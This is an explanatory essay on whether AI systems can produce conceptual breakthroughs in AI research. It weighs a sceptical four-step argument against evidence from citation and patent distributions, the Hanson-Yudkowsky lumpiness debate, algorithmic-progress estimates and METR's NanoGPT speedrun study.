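# Conceptual breakthroughs in AI research and whether AI can produce them

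## The argument that AI progress waits on a few big ideas

A conceptual breakthrough in AI research is a new idea that changes how the field frames or attacks its problems and that much later work builds on. The usual examples are the transformer, scaling laws and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Most research is incremental and improves an existing method within a frame that researchers already accept. AI systems now do a large share of the incremental work at some of the companies that develop them. People disagree about whether they can also produce breakthroughs, and forecasts of how soon AI might take over AI research depend heavily on the answer.

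A current AI system can rewrite a working training script, the program that builds an AI model from data, so that it produces an equally good model many times faster. This task is well specified, meaning that someone sets the goal and the test of success before the work begins. Is success at such a task any evidence that the system could invent a breakthrough comparable to the transformer?

Anthropic delegates a growing share of its development work to AI, according to its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's codebase, and that the company's engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. These figures don't show who decided what to build. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, described that April, Anthropic judged that the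 model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 still placed the newer model well below them.

### Language models and the three example ideas

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, that predicts what comes next in a text. Developers first train it to imitate an enormous body of human writing, adjusting the numbers so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually follows.

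Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model produces many outputs, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. When a program can do the scoring, for instance by running the model's code or checking its arithmetic, developers can repeat the cycle on a huge scale. Training compute, the total amount of calculation used in training, accounts for much of the cost.

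The transformer, which Google researchers proposed in 2017, is the network design behind nearly all current language models. Each word in a passage draws information directly from other words, and the network learns how much weight to give each one. Earlier designs processed a passage one word at a time and compressed it into a fixed-size memory. A transformer can process a whole passage at once during training, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

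Scaling laws describe how a model's prediction error falls as developers add data, compute and parameters. The simplest form is L = aC^(−b), where L is the error, C is compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%. That gain is small, but a company can estimate it before paying for a larger model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on tasks where no program can score its outputs. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the score. OpenAI used the method in 2022 to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

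### The four steps

The sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. A few insights account for most of the value of AI research.
2. Producing such insights takes an ability that incremental work does not exercise.
3. Current models have shown their strength in incremental, well-specified work.
4. So that strength is little evidence that AI will soon automate AI research.

A person can accept all four and still expect language models to keep improving for years, because the claim is that they will improve at the wrong thing.

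Skill at incremental work may be only weak evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but it is still some evidence. Its strength is the probability that AI would have this skill if the hypothesis were true, divided by the probability that it would have the skill if the hypothesis were false. The first probability is close to 1, because an AI system on the verge of automating research could surely speed up a training script. The sceptic holds that the second is nearly as high, because models that developers train on well-specified tasks would have become good at them anyway. Someone who started out giving the hypothesis a 20% chance should move to about 24% if the second probability is 0.8, but to about 56% if it is 0.2. Much of the dispute is about this second probability, and premises 1 and 2 are the sceptic's reasons for setting it high.

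### Who has argued for it

Writers on this side tend to defend one or two of the steps and take the others for granted. Thane Ruthenis covers more of them than most in *A Bear Case* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. Ruthenis expects none of the known ways of improving language models to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means something like AI that can act and innovate on its own. He thinks more imitation training will keep lowering prediction error, but that prediction error is a poor measure of usefulness. He expects reinforcement learning to make models reliable at certain fixed tasks, but not to generalize far beyond domains where answers are easy to check. He pictures a model's competence as separate points, the problems whose solutions were in its training data, each surrounded by a small neighbourhood of similar problems. On this picture, a model may fail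 at a task very similar to one it can do, whereas a person would usually succeed.

His remarks on brainstorming bear most directly on premise 2. He argues that a model can list research directions that look clever, but the human reader takes the decisive step of noticing which one deserves pursuit. He writes that models on their own are no better than chance at picking the good ideas. He raises a similar objection to reports of AI discoveries. In one case, he says, the scientists chose the problem because they already knew it held an easy gain, and he puts that choice at about 90% of the work. He adds that they then picked the correct hypothesis from those the model generated.

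Ruthenis is still worried about AI. He expects someone to find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and says it may be only a slight change to the present architecture. He guesses that few insights remain and that finding them will take 5 to 15 years. He thinks that, by default, everyone dies within a year of that. Others on the same forum expect general AI to need only a few innovations, perhaps a single big one, and regard scaling as the one big idea behind the progress so far.

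Parts of the post are out of date. Ruthenis wrote that software agents break down once a codebase becomes complex enough, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figures for 2026. The four-step argument can survive without that claim, since it assumes the engineering skill from the start. AI's progress in mathematics is harder for him to explain. He doubted that checking conjectures faster would lead to new paradigms, but he also wrote that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of his predictions might fail. AI systems have since proved famous open conjectures, and his case now depends a good deal on how much insight those proofs required.

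Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, gives a more practical version of premises 2 and 3 in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), a response to *AI 2027*, which forecasts that coding agents will mature into research agents and multiply the speed of AI progress. Lambert describes machine learning research as poking around in data, building intuitions and launching expensive training runs on a hunch. He argues that AI systems are moving towards rapid trial and error on narrow signals, such as prediction error or a benchmark score, which closely resemble the scores that reinforcement learning already uses. He grants that the resulting gains matter, but thinks that hunting for them would never have led anyone to attempt GPT-3, the 2020 model that showed how much scale alone could do. In Tülu 3, a project he worked on, a small set of artificial instruction-following data also improved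 the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find of the kind that steadily improving a score would not produce.

The example can also be used against his argument. A system that runs thousands of cheap trials will make lucky discoveries too, if a person or program looks at more than the score being optimized.

*AI in 2025*, a review essay on that year's models, also supports premise 3. It found that the models had improved at some of the things developers had explicitly optimised, such as coding, vision and benchmark scores, but had not improved comparably at everything else. This is what we would expect if premise 3 were true, though newer models have since overtaken the ones it reviewed.

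### Where each premise could fail

Premise 1 is a claim about history, and it would be false if progress had come mainly from bigger computers. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalled in a passage that Willison quotes that around 2011 the field seemed short of ideas, and that he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times as large. After GPT-3 he knew exactly what to do with one, and better algorithms became "a bonus, not a necessity". He added that this might not last forever. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, believes that it has already ended. He dates an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and thinks research is now returning, on much larger computers. But TheSequence points out that the leading models of 2026 still use transformers, and that their headline improvements are usually in areas such as better data,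 longer context, stronger reinforcement learning and tool use. Premise 1 would also be false if many such gains added up to most of the progress.

Jack Morris agrees that AI has advanced through a few breakthroughs, but he argues that new data made them valuable. In Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* (2025), he counts four: deep neural networks, transformer language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and models that reason at length before they answer. He argues that the underlying methods all existed by the 1990s, and that each breakthrough opened up a new source of data: labelled images, then web text, then human ratings, then programs that check answers. If data is the scarce resource, an AI system that lacked originality might still be good at finding or making it. Lambert quotes the same slogan with approval, which seems slightly at odds with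 his remarks on GPT-3 unless the decision to pursue a new kind of data is itself the insight.

Premise 2 requires that valuable ideas be hard to have, and that the skills of ordinary research not be enough to produce them. But an idea can be valuable because it works at scale, even if a dozen people had already thought of it. A breakthrough may also be a combination of smaller advances. The transformer joined several parts that already existed, and if ordinary research can produce each part, it may be able to produce the whole. Insight may also grow out of the abilities that everyday research uses, such as choosing the next experiment and noticing when a result is strange. Relevant evidence includes how researchers arrived at their best ideas, and whether models that get better at routine research also get better at proposing original work.

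An AI system that had found a good question for itself, or introduced a concept that other researchers adopted, would be direct evidence against premise 3. Hardly anyone has tested for this. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with researchers from AI companies, government and universities. They divide AI research into four levels, from lowest to highest: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. They knew of several benchmarks for the lowest level, a few for the second, and none for the top two. Existing tests also favour clean tasks over messy ones, which are harder to write and grade. The record of strength in well-specified work therefore partly reflects what evaluators have chosen to measure, and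 it does little to show whether models are bad at ideation or just haven't been tested on it.

Even if the three premises are true, the conclusion may not follow. Many people with experience of AI companies say that engineering makes up most of the labour, that good research judgment is fairly common, and that fast execution matters at least as much. AI that did only the engineering, very cheaply and very fast, could then speed up the whole enterprise without contributing any original ideas. The size of the speedup would depend on the work left to people. Toner and colleagues describe one model of the process that uses Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science which says that when some parts of a process speed up, the remaining parts increasingly limit the overall speed. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the other 20% at their old speed, the whole process would go only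 five times faster. The sceptic's argument therefore requires the human share to stay large, or the work in it to stay slow.

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) argues against a claim people often add to this argument, that if AGI needs a new paradigm, it must be far away. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for estimating how much longer something will last from how long it has already lasted. In a common version, a wait that has lasted *a* years has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting at least *t* more. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so this formula gives a one-quarter chance of an equally large advance within three years and a one-half chance within nine. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches one quarter at about five years.

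The only fact about AI that the calculation uses is a single waiting time, and the result depends on which advance one counts from. It still shows that an advance can need a breakthrough without being decades away, and Ruthenis, who estimates 5 to 15 years, never equated the two. Alexander adds that if scaling stalled, the large companies would test the many proposals they already have. If that is right, companies lack reasons to test new ideas rather than the ideas themselves, and an AI system that was good at running tests would be more valuable than premise 2 implies.

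More data may not settle the matter quickly. Toner and colleagues found that each camp could explain away the other's evidence. Someone who expects fast progress sees a weakness in current models as a tooling fault that better software will fix. Someone who expects slow progress suggests that each newly automated task was unusually easy to describe and assess. Neither camp could easily explain away an AI system that chose its own problem, without a human sifting its suggestions, and produced an answer that other researchers then built on for years.

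## What it means for the value of research to be heavy-tailed

According to premise 1 of the sceptical argument, the value of AI research is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few insights account for most of it. Wealth is also heavy-tailed, so the richest person in a crowd of a thousand may own more than everyone else put together. Height is not, because even the tallest person adds almost nothing to the crowd's combined height.

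### The Pareto law and the exponential

Mathematicians define a heavy tail by how quickly large values become rare. Let P(X > x) be the probability that an idea's value X is greater than x. The tail is heavy if this probability eventually falls more slowly than the exponential curve e^(−tx) for every positive number t, however small.

The standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto law, P(X > x) = x^(−a) for x of at least 1, where X is the value of an idea. Doubling x always divides the probability by the same number, 2^a, so an idea worth more than 1,000 is as likely to be worth more than 2,000 as an idea worth more than 10 is to be worth more than 20. A smaller a means a heavier tail. Under the exponential law, P(X > x) = e^(−x), each additional unit of value divides the probability by about 2.7, so very large values almost never occur. About one idea in 22,000 is worth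 more than ten times the average under the exponential law, compared with about one in 164 under a Pareto law with a = 1.5.

These formulas give the best ideas' share of the total value. Under the Pareto law, the top fraction q of ideas are those worth more than q^(−1/a). If a is above 1, the average idea is worth a/(a − 1), and ideas above any threshold are worth a/(a − 1) times that threshold on average. The top fraction's share is therefore q × q^(−1/a), or q^(1 − 1/a). If a is 1 or less, the average is infinite and this formula for the share no longer applies. Under the exponential law, the threshold is −ln q, ideas above it are worth one unit more than the threshold on average, and their share is q(1 − ln q).

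| Distribution | Share of value held by the top 10% | Share held by the top 1% | Fraction of ideas that holds half the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, a = 1.1 | 81% | 66% | 0.05% |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 46% | 22% | 13% |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 32% | 10% | 25% |
| Pareto, a = 3 | 22% | 5% | 35% |
| Exponential | 33% | 6% | 19% |

Personal wealth in the United States has an a of roughly 1.1, which implies that the richest 20% own about 86% of it, according to *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) calculates that the familiar rule that 20% of people hold 80% of something corresponds to an a of about 1.16.

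A Pareto tail with a = 3 is heavy by the mathematical definition, but its top 1% holds a slightly smaller share of the total than the top 1% of an exponential distribution. Premise 1 therefore needs something like a Pareto law whose exponent a is not far above 1, rather than just any heavy tail.

### Small samples and lookalike curves

A heavy tail makes the average of a small sample misleading. When a is 1.1, the true average is 11, but half of the value comes from about one idea in 2,000. A sample of 100 ideas has only a 5% chance of including one of these. The other 95% of samples average about 5.5, half the true figure. A sample that includes one averages too high, because that idea is worth at least 1,024 and by itself adds more than 10 to the sample's average.

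Larger samples reduce the error only slowly when values are heavy-tailed. With exponential values, four times as many observations halve the typical error. With a = 1.5 it takes eight times as many, and with a = 1.1 about 2,000 times as many. This makes it hard to judge an AI system by its first hundred research ideas. If human ideas followed the same distribution, most samples of a hundred ideas from good human researchers would contain no breakthrough either.

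It is also hard to tell which heavy-tailed law a set of data follows. The main alternative to the Pareto law is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Values tend towards this shape when many independent factors multiply together. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a Pareto tail is a straight line and a lognormal tail bends gradually downwards. The bend is easy to miss over a limited range. *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* (2018) shows this by fitting a Pareto tail to a lognormal one. The two agree over a long stretch, but the 20 highest values, which would represent breakthroughs, clearly depart from the fitted line.

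Many older estimates came from fitting a straight line to such a graph. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) warns that this method can give badly wrong exponents and doesn't show whether the data follow a Pareto law at all. It adds that real data usually follow such a law only above some minimum value, if at all.

### Citations

Citations are the most easily counted sign of an idea's influence. *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008) divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. Papers published in 1999 averaged about 39 citations in developmental biology and fewer than 6 in aerospace engineering, but after the division the distributions for different fields nearly coincided. A lognormal fitted them well, with a variance of 1.3 on the logarithmic scale. Under that lognormal, the top 1% of papers receive about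 12% of the citations and the top 10% receive about 44%. *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) repeated the test on a large scale and found that many fields were fairly similar, but with too many exceptions to call the distribution universal.

Brzezinski (2014), in *Power laws in citation distributions*, tested the Pareto law on the most-cited papers in 27 fields, using five-year citation counts for 2.2 million articles from 1998 to 2002. He rejected it in 13 fields. In the other 14, a ranged from 2.24 to 3.69 (he reports a + 1, as much of this literature does), and the law usually covered less than 1% of a field's papers. Even in those 14, he could seldom distinguish it from a lognormal. Computer science had the lowest a of all 27 fields, 1.78, and so the heaviest tail, but it was one of the 13 where he rejected the pure Pareto law.

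Citations are more concentrated within the work of famous scientists. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, found that the top 10% of a leading scientist's articles receive 71% of that person's citations on average, and the top 1% receive 30%. As a rough check on the shape of the distribution, if the top 10% receive 71%, the top 1% would receive about 50% under a Pareto law and about 31% under a lognormal, which is very close to the observed 30%.

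Citations measure attention, which can differ from value. Papers that already have many citations tend to attract more, so attention can be more unequal than value. Some papers go unnoticed for decades, and a five-year citation count misses them. Radicchi and colleagues caution that a paper cited far more than the average for its narrow field may matter less than a more ordinary paper in a field with wide uses.

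### Patents and returns to innovation

Financial returns are a more direct measure of value, and they are more unequally distributed. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, compared eight datasets on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The top 10% captured between 48% and 93% of the returns, compared with 33% under an exponential distribution. If the returns followed Pareto distributions, the exponent a would be between about 1.03 and 1.47, and the top 1% would hold between 23% and 86%. If they were lognormal, the top 1% would hold between 14% and 67%. Scherer and Harhoff conclude that even a funder with a large portfolio of projects can't diversify away the luck, and that a programme with many failures may still be a good one.

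Researchers disagree about which of the two shapes is right, as Sanditov (2005) describes in *Patent Citations, the Value of Innovations and Technological Trajectories*. Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel surveyed holders of German patents and found that a lognormal best fitted the patents worth more than 23,000 marks. Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen applied extreme value statistics to several data sets and found that a Pareto law fits better once the starting point of the tail is set correctly.

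A patent's value to its holder leaves out whatever competitors, customers and later inventors gain from it. For a basic idea that others use freely, those gains could be most of the value. Patent citation counts have a different weakness, since lawyers and examiners add many of the citations, sometimes to inventions the inventor had never heard of.

Both kinds of data also cover only ideas that someone thought worth publishing, patenting or funding. They leave out the many more that people quickly dropped, and counting those would make the value of ideas look more unequal. But they also leave out small improvements that nobody wrote up, which together may be worth a great deal. The evidence supports premise 1 in the sense that a minority of innovations brings in most of the measured returns. It doesn't show whether the top 1% of ideas in AI holds a fifth of the value or two thirds. Establishing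 that would require measurements of the gains from particular AI innovations.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on lumpiness

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018) that progress in AI is no lumpier than in other fields. Progress is lumpy when it arrives in a few large advances rather than many small ones. Hanson had debated the subject since 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a few powerful insights to matter far more. They cared because a team that found one enormous insight might leap ahead of everyone else, while a stream of small advances would tend to keep teams close together.

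Hanson relies mainly on the general literature on innovation, which he reads as showing that most value comes from many small improvements. In *Debating Yudkowsky* he adds that large innovations usually need many small ones to support them, and that most successes in AI came when cheaper hardware let people run old methods with more computing power. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he mentions the record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the largest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement.

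He also proposes a test using citations, which should be more unequal in some fields than in others if some fields are lumpier. He points to a paper in *Science* that describes citations in most disciplines as following the same lognormal curve once rescaled, so he expects citations of recent machine-learning papers to be distributed much as they are in other fields. The test could fail if citations depend only on an advance's rank within its field, because every field would then show the same curve however unequal its advances were, but he thinks this is unlikely.

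Yudkowsky's best-known counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. He writes in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the program studied no human games, became superhuman after three days of playing against itself, and had a simpler design than its predecessors. He argues that, on Hanson's view, accumulated knowledge of each subject should be a barrier to rapid gains, yet a better design made centuries of human knowledge about Go unnecessary. In one of his older arguments, he attributes humans' dominance over chimpanzees to a better brain design, whereas Hanson attributes it to the accumulation of culture.

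Hanson answered that one large advance should barely change anyone's estimate of how the sizes of advances are distributed, just as one large earthquake should barely change the estimate for earthquakes. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. The statistical point is right, but the comparison doesn't suit his view that small advances hold most of the value, because a few large earthquakes release most of the energy.

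In 2018 Hanson said that AI is about as lumpy as other fields. In the 2019 interview he went further and said that citations are not very lumpy in any field, because the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of the total. That claim is hard to reconcile with the top 10% receiving 44% of citations, and harder still with Scherer and Harhoff's figures for returns. Even if AI is no lumpier than other fields, premise 1 could still be true of it, because those fields are already very unequal.

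Even the comparison between fields is less certain than Hanson suggests. Computer science had the heaviest citation tail in Brzezinski's data, which predate modern deep learning. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) found that the top 20% of papers that use AI receive about 80% of the citations to such papers, a greater concentration than among other papers in the same disciplines. Most of these papers apply AI to other sciences, however, so they are only indirect evidence about research on AI itself.

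Later developments in AI have not clearly favoured either Yudkowsky or Hanson. One contributor to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong discussion, counted it in Yudkowsky's favour that developers mostly retrain systems without reusing old parts, and in Hanson's favour that human knowledge matters, since the leading systems relied heavily on imitating experts and mostly created no new knowledge. That last claim is out of date, because AI systems have since proved open conjectures.

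### Ideas, researchers and jumps

Unequal ideas, unequal researchers and sudden progress are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Researchers differ in output. O'Neale and Hendy (2012), in *Power Law Distributions of Patents as Indicators of Innovation*, found that the number of patents per applicant follows a power law in many countries. Frahm and Shepelyansky found that about 10% of the scientists at a leading university receive about 65% of its citations. These differences alone don't show that valuable ideas require a rare ability, although such a requirement would support premise 2.

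But luck alone could produce gaps this large. If all researchers were equally able and each had 20 ideas, with values drawn from a Pareto law with a = 1.1, the best one in 2,000 ideas would account for about half the total value. Only about 1% of researchers would have had any of those ideas, and that 1% would account for more than half the value. To show that ability matters, one would need evidence that the same people keep succeeding more often than they would by luck.

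Even if most ideas are worth little and a few are worth a lot, a large field could still advance quite smoothly. *Power-laws in economy and finance* explains that when a is above 1, the largest item's share of the total shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. With a = 1.5, the best of 1,000 ideas typically accounts for 3% or 4% of their combined value, and the best of a million accounts for about 0.3%.

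Progress can also jump when no single idea is especially valuable. A commenter on Hanson's post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb. Many small improvements each left the explosive yield at zero, until engineers had combined enough of them and it jumped to 22 kilotons. If some ability in AI has such a threshold, a system that makes only incremental improvements could still cause a sudden advance by supplying the last few.

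## How much of AI progress came from a few ideas

Many AI innovations save computation, so researchers can measure their value more directly than by counting citations. A compute-efficiency gain is the factor by which an innovation cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. To measure it, researchers train models of several sizes with the old method and the new one, and plot each model's prediction error against the compute used to train it. They pick an error level and compare how much compute each method needed to reach it. If the old method needed 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations and the new one needed 2 × 10^18, the gain is 3x.

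Successive efficiency gains multiply, so a 3x gain followed by a 2x gain cuts the computation needed to a sixth. Dividing the credit between them therefore requires logarithms. If the total gain is 1,000x, an idea that contributed 10x gets a third of the credit, because three such ideas would produce the whole gain.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used published results to estimate the total gain from better algorithms. They fitted a scaling law, L = A/N^α + B/D^β, to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, where L is the prediction error on standard test texts, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. They multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication, so that a later model is treated as a larger one trained on more data. They used the growth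 of these factors to measure algorithmic progress.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Projecting that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000x, but no comparison in the paper's data shows a gain of even 10,000x. (Later work often quotes the 22,000x figure for 2012 to 2023.) Developers also used about a million times more physical compute from 2014 to 2023, so on a logarithmic scale the added compute accounts for about 58% of the combined growth and ideas of every kind for 42%. A second method of dividing the credit gave algorithms only 5% to 40%.

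Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer contributed a 7.2x gain, with a confidence interval of 3.3x to 45.7x. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 20% of the 22,000x total, or almost two years of progress at the average rate. The next best-known improvement is DeepMind's 2022 correction to the scaling laws, named after its Chinchilla model. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary by Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the study, puts its value at 8 to 16 months of progress. On these figures, the two innovations together account for about 30% of the gain. Most of the progress must therefore have come from many smaller improvements, so premise 1 of the sceptical argument looks weak.

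### Looking for the small improvements

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for these improvements and could not find enough of them. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one modern component of a model with an older one and measure how much extra compute the model then needs. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, better placement of the steps that keep the network's internal numbers in range reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the simple formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input, reduced it by a factor of 1.17. Changes to the schedule that controls the size of each training adjustment reduced it by less than 5%.

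Even these figures are too high. Multiplying the gains from the separate improvements to the transformer since 2017 gives 3.55x, but a transformer with all the old components needed only 1.33x as much compute as a modern one. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would do worse than in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before the transformer. Going from the LSTM to the modern transformer gave a 7.9x gain at this small scale, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7x.

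The team then surveyed other studies to estimate the gains from innovations that it could not easily test. It settled on 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, 3x for better datasets, and 1.6x for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into pieces for the model. These multiply to just under 10x. Combined with the gains from the ablations, the total is about 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

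### Gains that grow with compute

Most of the missing factor may come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with a range of compute budgets and measured how fast their error fell towards the minimum any model could reach. The error above that minimum fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the modern transformer, where C is training compute. A transformer therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72, to match an LSTM trained with compute C. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's is proportional to C^0.28, so the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C. A transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of −0.089, so later refinements hardly changed how fast error falls with compute.

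An innovation whose gain grows in this way is scale-dependent. The other large scale-dependent innovation is the Chinchilla correction. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had recommended spending most of any additional compute on a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer following their rule would make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. The corrected rule, in the form that Gundlach and colleagues use, calls for a model 2.8 times larger and 3.5 times as much text. The efficiency lost by following the old rule grows with the size of the training run.

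According to MIT FutureTech's summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the first version of the paper, from November 2025, credited the transformer and the Chinchilla correction with 91% of the gain at the 2025 compute frontier of 2 × 10^23 operations. In the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930x gain by 2023, with close to 90% of it from scale-dependent changes. The latest revision lowers the total to 3,360x at 2023 compute levels. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7 and everything else 2.6, so the first two get 88% of the credit.

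| Estimate | Total gain | Transformer | Chinchilla correction | Everything else | Share of the two ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 22,000x | 7.2x | 2x to 4x | 760x to 1,530x | 27% to 34% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, latest revision | 3,360x | 352x | 3.7x | 2.6x | 88% |
| The same, plus their figures for datasets and tokenizers | 16,100x | 352x | 3.7x | 12x | 74% |

The two teams disagree because of an assumption about the transformer. Ho and colleagues assumed that it lowers the error by a fixed proportion, which makes its gain almost the same at 10^22 operations (6.6x) as at 10^25 (7.2x). If the gain instead grows with compute, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have grown every year as models became larger. Their formula attributes improvement to the passage of time, so it would count this growth as a steady supply of new inventions.

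The transformer's importance therefore depends on when it is measured, because its gain grows with scale. On the first version's curves, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) reports a gain of about 6x at 10^15 operations, 28x at 10^17 and 91x at the scale on which Google introduced the design in 2017. An innovation with a constant gain of 2x stays equally useful as computers grow, but accounts for a smaller share of the total gain. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers whose efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but stays at a constant 2x advantage over ordinary transformers.

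The 88% therefore depends on both ideas and spending on compute. Forethought notes that, in the first version's figures, the total gain was 21,400x with the historical growth in compute but only 155x with compute held at 10^18 operations. This supports premise 1, since two ideas did far more than the others to make large computers useful. But someone who had the transformer in 2017 and no larger computers would have received only a small part of the value it has today.

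### The NanoGPT speedrun

In April 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an apparently opposite result. It studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The contest began with a copy of the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, a version with 124 million parameters. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The average record was about 4.6% faster than the one before.

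A METR researcher, with help from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, rated each record for optimization depth, or how non-obvious the improvement is. Shallow changes include upgrading a software library or tuning a setting. Moderate changes need expertise; one example is a schedule that changes how much text the model processes at each step. A deep change is a novel idea or an unexpected application from another field, and a breakthrough is new research that others widely adopt. Shallow and moderate changes produced about 21x of the 31x improvement, which leaves about 1.5x for deep ideas and breakthroughs. On a logarithmic scale, shallow and moderate changes account for 89% of the improvement, almost exactly the share that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to two big ideas.

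METR's example of a breakthrough is Muon, which set the third record. Muon is an optimizer, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters based on its errors. The developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. Muon contributed at most a 1.5x speedup in the speedrun, since that was the combined gain from all the deep ideas and breakthroughs. If it has much value, most of that value lies outside the speedrun.

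The ratings describe the step that a contestant took, which may be much easier than developing the idea behind it. One record gained 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for computing how words draw information from one another. Switching to the tool was much simpler than building it. METR sorted the records by the origin of their ideas and found that imported ideas gave 6.7x, adapted ideas 3.0x and ideas invented in the contest 1.6x. Some of the credit for shallow and moderate work therefore belongs to harder thinking that other people had already done. In the first 20 records, contestants mostly caught up with published research, and Muon was the only invention, but a third of the later records were inventions. These later inventions have had less time to become widely adopted, which METR's definition of a breakthrough requires.

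Four of the records, from late 2025 and early 2026, are credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. Companies built all four agents specifically for machine-learning research. Hiverge's agent improved how the eight chips share work and changed some of the connections in the network. Intology's agent, Locus, merged several steps of the error calculation into one, and Aster Lab's made a program use the chips' memory more efficiently. Dualverse AI's agent, Station, changed the training schedule and found that the software had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

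METR rated all four agent records as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. It doesn't treat this as strong evidence that agents have shallower ideas, because recent human records are similar. If a fifth of human records were deep, four picked at random would include no deep ones 41% of the time. METR also doesn't know how much people guided the agents, how much compute they used, or how many attempts failed. The four records came before larger agent runs on the same contest.

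### Why both results can be true

The speedrun starts from a transformer, so none of the 31x gain comes from switching to that design. The contest also holds the model and the target error roughly constant, so it can't measure how gains grow with compute. The result shows that many modest improvements within an accepted design can add up to a large one. Gundlach and colleagues compare the transformer with its predecessor as computing power grew about a millionfold.

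Hans Gundlach checked whether the two sets of numbers agree in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. He estimates from the speedrun that efficiency improved by about 1.6x a year between 2019 and 2026, with model size and data held constant. His paper implies 1.58x a year for models trained with about 10^18 operations. He found no innovations in the speedrun that clearly depend on scale, and its improvements work about equally well on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

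The match is worse where the two periods overlap. For 2019 to 2023, his experiments predict a gain of 2.85x, while the speedrun implies 6.77x. Gundlach suspects that some of the speedrun's tricks work only in the speedrun, and that his paper missed some innovations. If missed innovations explain the whole difference, the share of the two big ideas would fall from 88% to about 80%.

### Extrapolation

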